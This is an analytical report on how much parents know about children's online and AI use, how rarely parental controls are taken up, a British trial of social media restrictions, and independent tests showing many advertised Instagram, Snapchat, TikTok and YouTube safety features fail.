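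Children's skills are also uneven. EU Kids Online (2026), a network of researchers, surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries. The children reported fairly strong skills in operating technology and communicating online, but weaker skills in judging information and understanding how algorithms choose what they see. Because the children assessed themselves, their actual skills may be weaker than reported.

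More skilled children may need more supervision in some respects and less in others. Livingstone and colleagues found that they came across more risky material, such as posts promoting self-harm or anorexia, but did not suffer more harm. They may even have suffered less, perhaps because they coped better with what they saw. A parent therefore can't assume that a skilled child sees nothing disturbing, or that a child who has seen something disturbing was harmed by it.

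### Whether parents know what their children do

Parents underestimate how much their children use AI. In spring 2026, Ipsos surveyed about 2,000 parents and 2,000 children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia for the Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit (FOSI, 2026). It found that 27% of parents thought their child had used generative AI (which produces text or pictures on request) in the past week, while 38% of children said they had. The gaps were smaller for scrolling through social media (46% of parents and 54% of children) and for posting on it (30% and 38%).

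These percentages compare parents and children as groups, so they don't reveal every mistake. Suppose the parents and children came from the same 100 families, and the children told the truth. If all 27 parents who answered yes were right, the other 11 of the 38 children who used AI, or 29%, had a parent who didn't know. If five of the 27 parents were wrong, only 22 of the users had a parent who knew, and the other 16, or 42%, did not. So 29% is the lowest possible figure. The same calculation gives at least 15% for scrolling through social media and 21% for posting.

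Burton and colleagues matched each child's answers with those of the parent, so they could directly count the parents who were mistaken. Among the children who had used generative AI, 16% had a parent who did not know they had used it. That is well below FOSI's minimum, but FOSI asked about use in the past week, while Burton and colleagues asked whether the child had ever used AI. A parent may know that a child uses AI without knowing whether the child used it that week. The Australian survey also took place between December 2024 and February 2025, more than a year before FOSI's.

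Only 5% of Australian parents whose children had used social media did not know about it, and 10% of those whose children had an account did not know about the account. Kaley's mother, who says she did not know that her daughter was on the apps, would have been unusual in this group, though parents of younger children were less likely to know.

Parents knew less about some of the things that could put a child in danger. When a child had shared their location with someone outside the family through an app, a quarter of parents did not know. Among parents whose 16- or 17-year-old had used a dating app, 54% did not know. A teenager has an obvious reason to keep quiet about a dating app, and parents who know about an Instagram account may assume they know about everything. In theory, parents could rely on a "fire alarm", meaning someone who alerts them to problems they don't see, but in these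 cases only the child can do that.

Parents can also misjudge how much they know. In Australia, parents of teenagers felt less aware of what their children did online than parents of younger children did, but they tended to know more about which technologies their children had used. One explanation is that teenagers do more online, so their parents can know about more of it and still miss more. These parents may also have a better idea of how much they are missing.

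YouGov, a polling company, surveyed 1,105 British parents of children aged 8 to 14 for DSIT's *Media Literacy Parents' study*, published in February 2026. It found that 80% were confident they knew which platforms their child used, while 24% were very confident about what the child saw there. DSIT treats this as a large drop, but some of it may arise because the second figure counts only parents who were *very* confident. Even so, it makes sense that parents know more about platforms than about content, because they can see which apps are on a phone, but videos are gone once the child has watched them.

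Schools may also leave parents uninformed about their AI rules, even parents who are skilled with ChatGPT. Ouders & Onderwijs found that three quarters of Dutch parents did not know how their child's school handled AI, although more than half of secondary-school pupils used it for schoolwork.

All these comparisons treat the child's answer as true, but nobody checked it against the child's phone. Children may exaggerate their use of AI because it sounds grown-up, or conceal things in case a parent reads the answers. FOSI found that children reported more online schoolwork and more social media use than their parents reported. Children have little reason to hide schoolwork, which suggests that parents miss a lot of ordinary activity, but children might also exaggerate it to make a good impression. The Australian survey began shortly after Parliament passed the minimum-age law, and Burton and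 colleagues think the public debate may have made parents more alert and children less willing to report bad experiences on social media.

FOSI's funding is another reason for caution. Disney and TikTok supported the research, and FOSI's members include Google, Roblox, OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies have an interest in results that make online safety look like a job for families. FOSI calls family conversation "the strongest online safety tool", but the evidence in its announcement is that nine in ten children feel they can talk to their parents, which doesn't show that talking keeps them safer than other measures would. The survey did include a finding unfavorable to the industry, that only 27% of parents thought technology companies were effective at protecting children from harmful content. FOSI also did not weight its sample to match the population, so the percentages may not hold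 for all families.

Governments have interests as well. DSIT published its survey to support a campaign called "You Won't Know until You Ask", and the survey's main finding, that parents didn't know, fit the campaign's message. The campaign may have influenced which two percentages DSIT compared, but that doesn't make the finding wrong.

### What more skilled parents do

Parental mediation is researchers' term for what parents do to shape a child's use of media. Enabling mediation includes talking about what the child does online, explaining risks, checking afterwards and using technical controls. Restrictive mediation means limiting what the child may do. For *Parental mediation of children's online risks*, Helsper, Veltri and Livingstone (2024) surveyed 6,400 parents of 6- to 14-year-olds in eight European countries and found that parents with better digital skills did more of both.

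The difference was very small. A parent whose skill was one standard deviation higher, roughly the step from an average parent to one more skilled than five in six, scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on enabling mediation. That would move her from about 50th to 52nd place among 100 parents ranked from least to most enabling mediation. For restrictive mediation, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations.

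Parents' sense of control mattered more. A parent who was one standard deviation more confident that she could protect her child from online threats scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on enabling mediation, enough to move her from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. A parent may have this confidence because her child listens to her, whether or not she is good with computers. The survey can't show which came first, since talking to their children a lot may also make parents feel more in control.

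Helsper and colleagues also asked parents how likely they thought various online risks were and how much harm each would do. More skilled parents thought the risks slightly less likely. Parents with average skills expected the most severe harm, while both the least and the most skilled expected less. Helsper and colleagues had predicted the pattern for harm, reasoning that parents with few skills might not know about the dangers, and that those with average skills might know enough to worry but doubt that they or their children could cope. They thought the most skilled might have found that things go wrong less often than the news suggests.

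The published numbers are weak evidence that expected harm rises with parents' skill and then falls among the most skilled. Allowing the relationship to curve reduced the unexplained variation in parents' answers by less than 0.2%. The paper's fuller analysis, which adjusts for age, country and other differences, also seems to contradict the pattern. It gives a positive figure for the square of the skill score and no figure for the score itself, which produces a curve that keeps rising with skill. A rise followed by a fall would need a negative figure for the square. The paper may have left out a term or reversed a sign.

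The results on restriction are also odd, because they suggest that parents restricted older children considerably more than younger ones. Burton and colleagues found that Australian parents relied on rules less as children grew up, as one would expect. The European scale may have been reversed, so that higher scores meant more freedom. If so, more skilled parents restricted their children slightly less, and only the finding on enabling mediation would support the claim that skilled parents do more.

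The survey also dates from early 2015, before TikTok or ChatGPT existed, and parents rated both their own skills and their children's. Most of the ten risks concerned advertising, spending and personal data, and none involved sexual approaches by strangers. Helsper and colleagues think the general pattern should still hold but say future studies need to test it on other kinds of risk.

The newer Australian figures also point to a small link between parents' confidence with technology and supervision. Among confident parents, 71% used parental controls, compared with 65% of other parents, and 70% monitored what their child did online, compared with 64%.

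### Whether to train the parents

Helsper and colleagues conclude that parents would probably benefit from better digital skills, but their own results suggest the benefit would be modest. The Australian figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a course made every unconfident parent confident, and confidence alone explained why confident parents used controls more. Among the 36% of parents who had lacked confidence, the share using controls would rise from 65% to 71%, which would raise the share among all parents by about two percentage points. The true effect could be smaller, since confident parents may differ in other ways, such as having more time or money. A course that taught parents about controls directly might do better than one on general skills.

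Few parents give ignorance as their reason for avoiding difficult subjects. Burton and colleagues asked parents who had not discussed any sensitive online topic with their child in the past year why they hadn't. The most common answer, from 45%, was that they had done so earlier. Another 40% trusted the child or thought the child could stay safe. Only 9% were unsure how to begin, and 4% said they didn't know enough about the subject. These answers probably understate parents' ignorance, because parents who have never heard of a danger can't give that as their reason for not discussing it. Just 8% of all parents had talked about sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate pictures, and 11% had discussed how people use or misuse generative AI.

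Training might therefore do more good if it told parents about particular dangers and what to ask about them. Most parents can understand why a stranger would ask their daughter to move to a private chat without knowing how to edit a video. The Dutch results suggest that many already know more than a 12-year-old about scams and unsafe shops. But they may not know that their child has come across one. In the British focus groups, one parent thought it would be enough to know the terms and some of the risks, so that they could start a conversation.

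In Australia, 92% of children whose parents regularly talk to them about online safety said they would tell their parent if something went wrong online, compared with 79% of other children. The talks may not be the cause, since families that get on well probably talk more about everything, but a parent can start one without any technical skill. Such conversations may be getting rarer in Europe. EU Kids Online found that 50% of children said their parents talked to them about what they did online, down from 66% in 2020. Over the same period, parents came to rely more on technical controls.

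Parents are also hard to reach. In the YouGov survey for DSIT, 61% of parents had not come across any online safety resources, or could not remember whether they had. The parents who sign up for a course may well be the ones who already supervise their children most closely.

Even a well-trained parent depends on what the companies have built. Livingstone and colleagues warn that "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, can work on children no matter how skilled they are. They would presumably work on parents too. A parent who knows what to look for may still not find the setting she needs, or the setting may not work.

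## Records and trials of parental controls

About two-thirds of the parents in Burton and colleagues' Australian survey said they used parental controls. Companies report far lower rates of use for their own tools, in one case fewer than one teenager in a hundred. Both could be right, because a mother who limits her son's phone to two hours a day through Apple's settings would answer yes in the survey but wouldn't appear in Snapchat's records. Some parents may also exaggerate, since saying yes sounds responsible. Company records avoid that problem, but companies choose which numbers to release.

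### Television and cable

Take-up of parental controls was already low before social media. The V-chip, a television component, blocks programmes according to their ratings. Parents enter a password and choose which ratings to allow. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has required the chip since January 2000 in every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more, but parents don't have to use it.

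By July 2001, 40% of American parents had a television with a V-chip, but only 17% of those owners, or 7% of all parents, used it to block sex or violence, according to the Kaiser Family Foundation's *New V-Chip and TV Ratings Study Release* (2001). Next TV's *Ratings top V-chips as screens* reports from the same research that 53% of the owners didn't know their set contained the chip. If none of those parents used it, then 36% of the owners who knew about it did (17 of every 47). Lack of awareness therefore explains much of the low use, but nearly two-thirds of the parents who knew about the chip still didn't use it.

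More than half of all parents had used the ratings themselves to decide what their children could watch, which does not require opening a menu.

Cable subscribers used blocking even less. In the 1990s cable companies often scrambled pornographic channels imperfectly, so pictures or sound could reach homes that had not paid for them. A 1996 law let any subscriber request a full block for free. Fewer than 0.5% did so between March 1996 and May 1997, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). That figure includes subscribers with no children at home, so the share among parents could have been higher.

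The government argued that so few requests proved that blocking on request did not work. It wanted to keep a stricter rule that required cable companies to scramble the channels fully or show them only between 10pm and 6am. The Court struck that rule down by five votes to four. The trial court had considered three explanations for the low demand: blocking might not be effective, subscribers might not have heard about it, or the stray pictures might not have worried them much. The government needed to prove the first, but the evidence fitted the third equally well and did not settle whether subscribers had heard about blocking. Any figure for how many parents use a control is open to the same doubt, because those who don't use it may be unable to, may never have heard of it, or may have decided against it.

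In his dissent, Breyer (2000) called the two rules "default rules". One left the channel on until the subscriber objected, and the other blocked it until the subscriber asked for it. The choice between them matters most in homes where the parents do nothing.

### Free televisions for 110 families

Jordan and Woodard (2003), in *Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use*, tested whether parents would use a V-chip more if they had one at home and someone had shown them how it worked. They randomly assigned 150 families around Philadelphia, each with a child aged 7 to 10, to three groups. Fifty-eight families received a free television with a V-chip, and researchers taught the mothers to program it and explained the ratings. Another 52 received the same television and a tour of its features, including the parental controls menu. The other 40 received money instead. The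 researchers hid the study's purpose, and only 11% of parents guessed it, so few parents would have used the chip just to please them.

A year later, nine of the 110 families with a new television had the V-chip switched on. Another 14 had got it working but later turned it off, and ten had tried it but could not get it to work properly. The remaining 77 said they had never used it.

Training may have helped a little, but nearly two-thirds of the mothers who had a personal lesson never tried the chip. Among the trained families, 21 of 58 tried it, compared with 12 of 52 in the other group. Jordan and Woodard call the trained families "significantly more likely" to try it, but this is doubtful. If training had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

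The chip was hard to use. Parents had to get through at least five menus, which disappeared if they took too long, and then lock their choices with a password. Several families missed that last step and didn't know that the chip was blocking nothing. About a third of the families said their television could not block programmes by rating, although the researchers had told them it could.

But many parents had reasons for not using the chip that a simpler menu would not have changed. Of the families who never tried it, 32% said they didn't need it and another 23% said they trusted their children to choose sensibly.

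Jordan and Woodard then removed the difficulty of setting up the chip by going to the homes of 28 families and programming it as the parents wished. They asked the families to leave it on for a month. The mothers typically rated their satisfaction at 8 out of 10. Sixteen said they were very likely to go on using the chip, seven said somewhat likely and two said not at all likely. The chip also made many of them more aware of what was in the programmes their children watched.

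The set-up was probably a real obstacle for these mothers. But most had chosen mild settings that seldom blocked a favourite programme, which may be why the month went smoothly. They were also predicting their own behaviour, and the larger study had already found 14 families who got the chip working and then switched it off.

### What the companies have counted

In January 2024 U.S. Senator Alex Padilla asked the heads of Discord, Meta, Snap and TikTok how many minors used their services and how many of those had a parent who used the company's supervision tools. Only Evan Spiegel of Snap gave numbers, according to the transcript in *Senate Hearing 118-497*. He believed that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States, that about 200,000 parents used its Family Center, and that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's.

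Science News Explores' *U.S. lawmakers look for ways to protect kids on social media* reported a share of 2%, which is 400,000 divided by 20 million. Other published percentages are lower because they divide by Snapchat's teenage users worldwide. Spiegel did not make clear whether all the linked accounts were American, and if some were abroad, the American share was below 2%. His numbers also imply two linked teenagers for every parent, which seems high and suggests that the numbers were rough.

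At Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, 15,000 parents had connected to 15,500 children's accounts, according to The Hill's report on the company's later written answers. Discord had about 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States, so at most about 0.6% of them had a connected parent. The worldwide share is harder to work out because Citron (2024), in *Questions for the Record*, declined to publish the company's total number of users under 18. TikTok and Meta gave no detailed figures in their written answers.

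The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* reported, citing unnamed insiders, that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022. In a passage quoted by ITP.live, the newspaper added that only a single-digit percentage of the parents in those families had changed any of their child's settings. Together, these figures mean that fewer than 1% of teenagers on Instagram had a parent who had changed a setting. The other parents using supervision may still have been monitoring their children, since it also lets them see things such as whom their child follows.

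In *Our Work to Help Provide Young People with Safe, Positive Experiences*, Mark Zuckerberg's testimony for the same Senate hearing, Meta said that over 90% of American families who chose supervision were still using it after 30 days. This figure is much more flattering, but it leaves out families who never turned supervision on. If 50 families in 1,000 turned it on and 46 kept it for a month, Meta could report 92%, although fewer than 5% of the 1,000 would be using it.

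In August 2026 Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified in the case that a group of US states have brought against Meta. According to eNCA (2026), he could not recall whether the company had ever disclosed what percentage of teenagers' accounts had parental controls turned on.

Jurors also saw take-up figures for two tools that teenagers could turn on without a parent. Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling, had reached 1.8%, and Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, had reached 8.7%. Teenagers can presumably find a setting in Instagram, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain these low figures. Many may not have wanted the tools. Similarly, low take-up among parents doesn't prove they are bad with technology.

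Fortune (2026) reports that Mosseri objected to the states' emphasis on the low numbers. He conceded that Meta had not disclosed them but, according to SBS, said that the company later turned the features on by default for teenagers. The default probably makes a large difference to how many accounts have them on. Meta told the Senate in testimony that 99% of teenagers it had placed on its strictest content setting were still on it a year later. That is far above the share who turned on Take a Break themselves, though it doesn't show that the teenagers liked the setting or even knew about it.

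Since 2024 Instagram has automatically put teenagers into restricted Teen Accounts. According to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts*, those under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. The restrictions therefore apply even if a parent does nothing, unlike the V-chip, which blocked nothing until a parent set it up. This helps the parents who know least about the technology, provided that the settings work as Meta describes and Meta knows the child's age.

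It also makes future take-up figures harder to interpret. Meta says parents can give permission to loosen the content setting only if they have turned on supervision, so if the share of supervised accounts rises, some of the new supervisors will be parents who signed up to relax the rules.

Parents who supervise a Teen Account can now also see which topics their child has asked Meta's AI chatbot about in the past seven days, according to Meta. Only supervising parents can see these topics, so few parents can be using the feature if supervision is still about as rare as it was in 2022. The feature may matter more than most, because parents underestimate how much their children use AI and seldom talk to them about it.

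### A month of restrictions in Britain

Take-up figures can't show what happens in homes where parents enforce limits. The research company Savanta interviewed 309 young people aged 13 to 17, and a parent of each, for the British government in spring 2026. In May, 231 of the families tried one of three restrictions, and the other 78, the control group, changed nothing. Parents set up the restrictions with the phone's own controls, following written instructions. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) draws on these interviews and on a second round in June, which reached all but two of the families.

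The restrictions covered Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit. They left out WhatsApp, iMessage and YouTube, though some parents restricted these anyway.

| Restriction | Followed it fully | Mostly followed it, with small changes | Did not follow it | Main benefits reported | Main costs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day for each app | 32 of 75 (43%) | 28 (37%) | 15 (20%) | More deliberate use, better concentration | Conversations cut short, repeated requests for more time |
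| No social media from 9pm to 7am | 53 of 81 (65%) | 23 (28%) | 5 (6%) | More sleep, calmer evenings | Missed late-evening chats, little change in daytime use |
| Apps removed | 51 of 73 (70%) | 19 (26%) | 3 (4%) | Better concentration, more time with family | Lost contact with friends, a difficult first week |

Many families in all three groups reported better sleep, mood and concentration. Reports of better sleep were most consistent in the curfew group, whose rule applied only at night. Teenagers with a 15-minute limit often began to ration their time, messaging friends rather than scrolling. Some who had lost the apps completely said they felt calmer after the first week.

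The restrictions often moved screen time rather than reducing it. Teenagers switched to YouTube, television and games, and those with a curfew used their apps more before 9pm. One parent had expected removing the apps to reduce time on the phone, but found that "it just transferred to other places". Some teenagers in every group also got round the limits.

The children who lost Snapchat suffered most socially, because many friendship groups made their plans there. Many parents assumed that their children could talk to friends on WhatsApp instead, but the children often didn't have their friends' phone numbers, which WhatsApp requires, and they thought of it as an app for parents and older relatives. These parents may have known how to use WhatsApp, but they didn't know how teenagers used it, and a course in phone settings would not have taught them that.

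Schoolwork suffered in some families because the trial fell during exam season. One 16-year-old missed group calls where friends revised together, and some families restored TikTok because their child used it to revise. During the half-term holiday, teenagers with no trips or sport found the restrictions harder to bear.

### Mistakes in setting up the controls

Some parents locked the whole phone at 9pm instead of just the social media apps. Others accidentally blocked alarms, homework tools or travel functions. In the 15-minute group, some families set a single limit for all six apps together, which cut the child's total allowance from a possible 90 minutes a day to 15. Parents also forgot their PINs or applied a limit to the wrong thing. Savanta thinks differences in parents' digital confidence probably explain why some blocked educational services such as Google Classroom.

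Lack of skill therefore did matter, but the mistakes that came to light mostly made the restrictions too strict. This may be because teenagers complain when a setting blocks too much, whereas a setting that blocks too little can go unnoticed. The Philadelphia parents who forgot to lock the V-chip with a password thought they had set it up, and a seven-year-old was unlikely to complain that the television was showing too much. Some British parents may have made similar mistakes that neither they nor Savanta discovered.

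### Why the curfew asked least of parents

Families told Savanta that the curfew was the easiest restriction to enforce. One reason is that a parent can set the hours once, and the phone then blocks the apps automatically every evening.

The 15-minute limit was also automatic, but parents had to keep making decisions about it. With six apps, a teenager could reach a limit six times a day, or 180 times in a 30-day trial, while the curfew started only 30 times. Each time they reached a limit, teenagers could ask for more time, and parents who gave in had to remember to restore the limit. "Oh, sugar, I forgot to put that control back on," one recalled. Many of these parents had set up the limit without much trouble, so they lacked time and patience rather than skill.

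The curfew, a cap in the terms of the economic models, was also easier to defend. It resembled a bedtime, which many families already had, and it left teenagers free to talk to their friends during the day. A parent doesn't need to know which apps are risky, or what happens on them, to decide that a 14-year-old should be asleep at midnight.

Although app removal had a slightly higher rate of full compliance than the curfew, it was not necessarily easier. Deleting an app takes one decision, but some parents then spent weeks arguing about it and blocking workarounds. Families widely regarded removal as too strict to keep up for long, whereas many continued the curfew after the trial.

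Even the curfew may have gone more smoothly than it would in ordinary life. Parents could blame the study for the rule, which several said reduced arguments, and everyone knew it would end after a month. Older teenagers thought 9pm was too early, particularly at weekends, and a parent who wanted to keep the rule for years would have to answer that objection without a study to blame.

### What caused the improvements

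Savanta does not claim that the restrictions caused the benefits families described, and the trial could not have shown that they did, mainly because families chose their groups. Recruiters explained all four options and then put each family in the one it felt most comfortable with. Many families in the curfew group already had a similar rule, such as handing over phones at bedtime, so the curfew may have changed little for them. Families who chose to remove the apps may have been unusually determined, which could explain why they complied so well.

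The control group doesn't solve this problem because its members had chosen to change nothing. If they slept worse than the curfew group in June, the cause might be the curfew or whatever made the curfew families willing to try one. Some families also followed the rules of a group other than the one they had joined, which further weakened the comparison.

The trial coincided with exams, a school holiday and good weather. A 16-year-old may have concentrated better in May because of an exam in June. Savanta relied on what the teenagers and their parents said, and nobody checked what the teenagers did on their phones. Families were offered a £20 bonus for completing both interviews and the restriction. Public debate may also have influenced the answers, particularly in the 75 interviews held on or after the day the government announced its ban for under-16s.

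A randomised trial would deal with the problem that families choose for themselves whether to use controls. The Philadelphia study assigned families at random, but it measured whether they used the V-chip, not whether their children were better off. Born in Bradford, a British research programme, is leading a randomised trial that will restrict social media for whole school classes. Restricting a whole class should reduce the isolation that many teenagers in Savanta's study felt because their friends were still online. The results will therefore be better evidence of what a rule for everyone can achieve than of what one family can achieve alone.

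Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone reviewed earlier research on parental controls in *Do Parental Control Tools Fulfil Family Expectations for Child Protection?* (2024). Some studies reported benefits, others found no effect, and some found harm, for instance to trust between parent and child. Most of these studies compare families who already use controls with families who don't, and parents often turn to controls because a child is in trouble. A study could therefore find more problems in homes with controls even if the controls helped.

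### Parents who side with the child

A parent may also know about a limit and have the skill to enforce it, but disagree with it. Facebook's age limit is the clearest example. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires commercial websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. Facebook avoided this requirement by barring children under 13.

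In *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook about Age* (2011), boyd, Hargittai and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Of those with a 12-year-old, 55% said the child already had a Facebook account, and about three-quarters of these parents had helped create it. They knew what their child wanted and judged it acceptable, whereas Kaley's mother says she didn't know her daughter was on Instagram.

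To Facebook, a parent who helped a 12-year-old open an account looks the same as one who failed to supervise, because in both cases the child has an account. Better controls or a course might help a father who didn't know about the account, but they wouldn't change the mind of one who helped his daughter open it because her cousins were all on Facebook.

Some parents gave up on the restrictions during the British trial. One said that after about a week the apps "either got unblocked or reinstalled because she felt she needed them". Another was getting messages from the child while at work and decided that the restriction was "just not worth the arguments". The first parent seems to have accepted the daughter's view of what she needed, while the second may still have believed in the restriction but no longer had the energy to defend it. An automatic curfew might have helped the second parent,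 but probably not the first.

Savanta found that families coped better when both parents supported the rule. If a mother refuses an extra half-hour and the father grants it, the child soon learns to ask him. Controls that let either parent override a limit make this easier, and parents admitted giving in under pressure.

Parental consent rules face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Science News Explores reports that India and Brazil require a parent's consent before children can use sites that collect their data, and some US states have passed their own consent laws. In his Senate testimony, Zuckerberg supported a law that would make app stores get a parent's approval whenever a teenager under 16 downloads an app. This would spare parents from dealing with each app separately, but it would also move much of the work from Meta to Apple, Google and parents.

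A consent rule gives parents formal authority, but they may not have the time or knowledge to use it. A mother who gets a request for a new game while she is making dinner has a few seconds to decide, and the person best placed to tell her about the game is the child who wants it. Like the busy superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, she may approve the request without reading it. The company would then have a record of her consent, even though she learned nothing about the game.

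Even a parent who reads everything may consent. That is a success if legislators want families to decide for themselves. But legislators who think no 12-year-old should be on social media can't rely on parental consent to keep children that age off it, because many of their parents disagree.

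## Outside tests of safety features

Parents who rely on Instagram's Teen Accounts to protect their children are trusting Meta's description of them. An outsider can check that description without knowing how Meta built the product, just as a crash tester can check whether an airbag inflates without knowing how its sensor works. The tester picks one of the company's promises, opens accounts that match the people it covers, creates the situation it describes, and records what happens. Security engineers call this black-box testing because it examines only how the product behaves.

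### One promise, tested three times

Meta's *Continuing to Make Instagram Safer for the Youngest Members of Our Community* (2021) announced that adults could no longer start a private chat with a teenager who didn't follow them. A tester can check this by trying to start a chat from an adult's account with a teenager's account that doesn't follow it. If even one message arrives, the promise is false, because Meta didn't say that the limit would work only most of the time.

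Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee whose daughter received requests for sex on Instagram, ran this test in March 2025, four years after the promise, and an adult's message got through. When researchers repeated the test in June and July, Instagram stopped the adult. According to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, the September 2025 report on these tests, Meta had closed the gap by April. But it had not deleted the chats the testers had already started or added warnings to them.

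A larger study tested the feature again in 2026. Adults still couldn't start a chat, but if a teenager wrote first, the adult could reply freely, even if the teenager didn't follow him. Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* that the researchers considered the protection "compromised". Meta answered that a teenager who writes to an adult wants to connect, so the feature was working as intended.

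Who is right depends on which version of Meta's promise one reads. The company's list of safety tools mentions only adults *starting* chats, and by that wording the feature passes. But Facebook, as the company was then called, told US legislators that the change would "prevent adults from sending messages to people under 18 who don't follow them". An adult's reply to a teenager who doesn't follow him is such a message, so by this wording the feature fails. Choosing between the two requires careful reading rather than knowledge of software. Journalists can make mistakes here too. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* (2026) carries a correction because it had implied that an Instagram limit on contact between adults and teenagers was failing, when according to the study it worked as intended.

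### Forty-seven tools on Instagram

Béjar had found faults in most of the tools he tried, and he wanted others to check his work. He approached Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who co-directs Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research lab at New York University and Northeastern University. *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens* (Hendrix, 2025) is an interview with both of them. Béjar also brought in Fairplay, an American advocacy group, and the Molly Rose Foundation, a British one whose chair lost his 14-year-old daughter to suicide. Edelson's lab then tested the tools again with new accounts. Béjar worked with the lab, so the second round was not completely separate from the first, but its results don't depend on his word.

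The testers started from the 53 entries on Meta's own list of tools for teenagers and parents. They dropped four that had little to do with safety and two that they couldn't test without uploading harmful content. For each of the other 47, they wrote a short scenario and acted it out with accounts for a teenager, a supervising parent, and an adult or teenager with bad intentions. They kept Instagram's default settings, as a parent handing over a new phone probably would. They tested the accounts when new and again after two weeks, and recorded the screen.

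In 2019 Meta announced that Instagram would ask people to reconsider hurtful comments, and gave an example of such a comment. In a test that took only a few seconds, the testers posted that example from one teenage account to another, and no prompt appeared.

A tool got a red grade if Instagram had removed it, or if a user could get around it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort. It got yellow if it worked as described but had some limitation, such as being off by default. It got green only if it worked, prevented harm rather than reducing it, helped the wider community, and was on by default.

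| What the tools were for | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent on the app | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental supervision | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) | 8 (17%) |

In *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025), Fairplay told the press that just 17% of the tools worked as Meta described, and its director said that more than 80% did not work as advertised. The grades don't support this, because tools graded yellow also worked as described. Under the written grading rules, 17 of the 47 tools, or 36%, did what Meta had said. Marking a tool down for being off by default is reasonable, since few people turn such tools on, but a tool can be off by default and still work as described.

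The report says that nine of the 30 red tools seemed to be discontinued and that users could easily defeat another 20, which leaves one unexplained. Only two of the time tools worked as described, so they presumably got the two green grades, even though one is an activity dashboard that users have to turn on.

More importantly, Meta's list is made up of announcements, some of which overlap. The limit on adults' messages appears in both 2021 and 2024, so one fault could count twice. Another entry only announced that Teen Accounts were coming to the European Union. The 64% is therefore a share of Meta's announcements and doesn't measure how much of a teenager's protection is missing.

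The tests also found that Instagram recommended violent, sexual and self-harm material to the teenage test accounts, and that the linked parent's account showed no sign of it. Meta had told parents that they could see which topics their teenager was looking at, but the tool showed only topics that the teenager had picked from a list. The approval tool worked as Meta had promised, requiring the parent's permission for changes to a teenager's settings.

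### Four platforms and two questions

In June 2026 a team led by Edelson published *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, a test of 86 safety features that Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had advertised. The testing took seven months, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* A feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically use it, according to the team's own summary, the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*.

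The second question identifies controls that work but that hardly anyone will use, such as the V-chip, which users had to go through five menus to reach. In the 2025 tests, a teenager who wanted notifications only for friends' messages had to go through 50 switches on 10 screens.

Of the 86 features, 35 passed and 51 failed. According to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*, the researchers could not trigger nine features and called them missing. Another 34 were broken, and 12 of those were also hard to find. The last eight worked but were too deep in the settings for a child to be likely to use them. So 43 features, exactly half, did not work as described, and headlines saying that more than half don't work are slightly too strong.

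| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 (73%) | 3 |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 (55%) | 10 |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 (50%) | 12 |

These counts follow from the percentages Duffy reports and add up to 51. Northeastern's chart instead shows 20 failures for Instagram and ten for YouTube, which would make the total 50.

The table is not a safety ranking. One more pass would have cut Snapchat's failure rate to 64%, and a platform that advertised no safety features would have had no failures. Horváth (2026), in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*, notes that the study does not claim to show which platform is safest.

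All the tools meant to stop users from mistreating each other failed, on all four platforms, and only about a third of the tools against compulsive use passed. The features that succeeded were simpler. Instagram makes new teenage accounts private by default, and TikTok gives children who sign up as under 13 a version without search or messaging. Edelson mainly concluded that safe defaults work very well, and that removing a risky service instead of adding safeguards to it also works for the youngest users. A parent or legislator can apply this without technical knowledge by asking which protections are on from the first day and which services the company has removed.

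The 2026 study left out parental controls, which the companies say make time limits and other features harder for a child to get past. Its results therefore describe children whose parents have not set up these controls, which is most teenagers, judging by the companies' take-up figures.

### The companies' objections

Meta called the first report "misleading, dangerously speculative", according to The Independent's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*, and told Duffy that the second was "fundamentally flawed". Both times it said that teenagers in Teen Accounts see less sensitive content, get less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. This could be true even if most of the individual tools are broken, since a few strong default settings might account for most of the improvement. But Meta gave no figures in these replies,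 and a parent can't tell from an average improvement whether a particular tool works.

Some of Meta's other objections do bear on the method. Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*, a later version of the same news story, reports Meta's complaint that the testers graded many tools on what they wished the tools would do. Meta's example was a feature that lets users hide comments by hand. The testers agreed that it worked, but faulted it for leaving the job to the victim. Meta has a point, and it applies to the yellow grades in general and to the reminders to take a break, which the 2026 study criticised because a teenager can dismiss them. A company that promises a reminder and delivers one has kept its promise, even if the reminder does little good.

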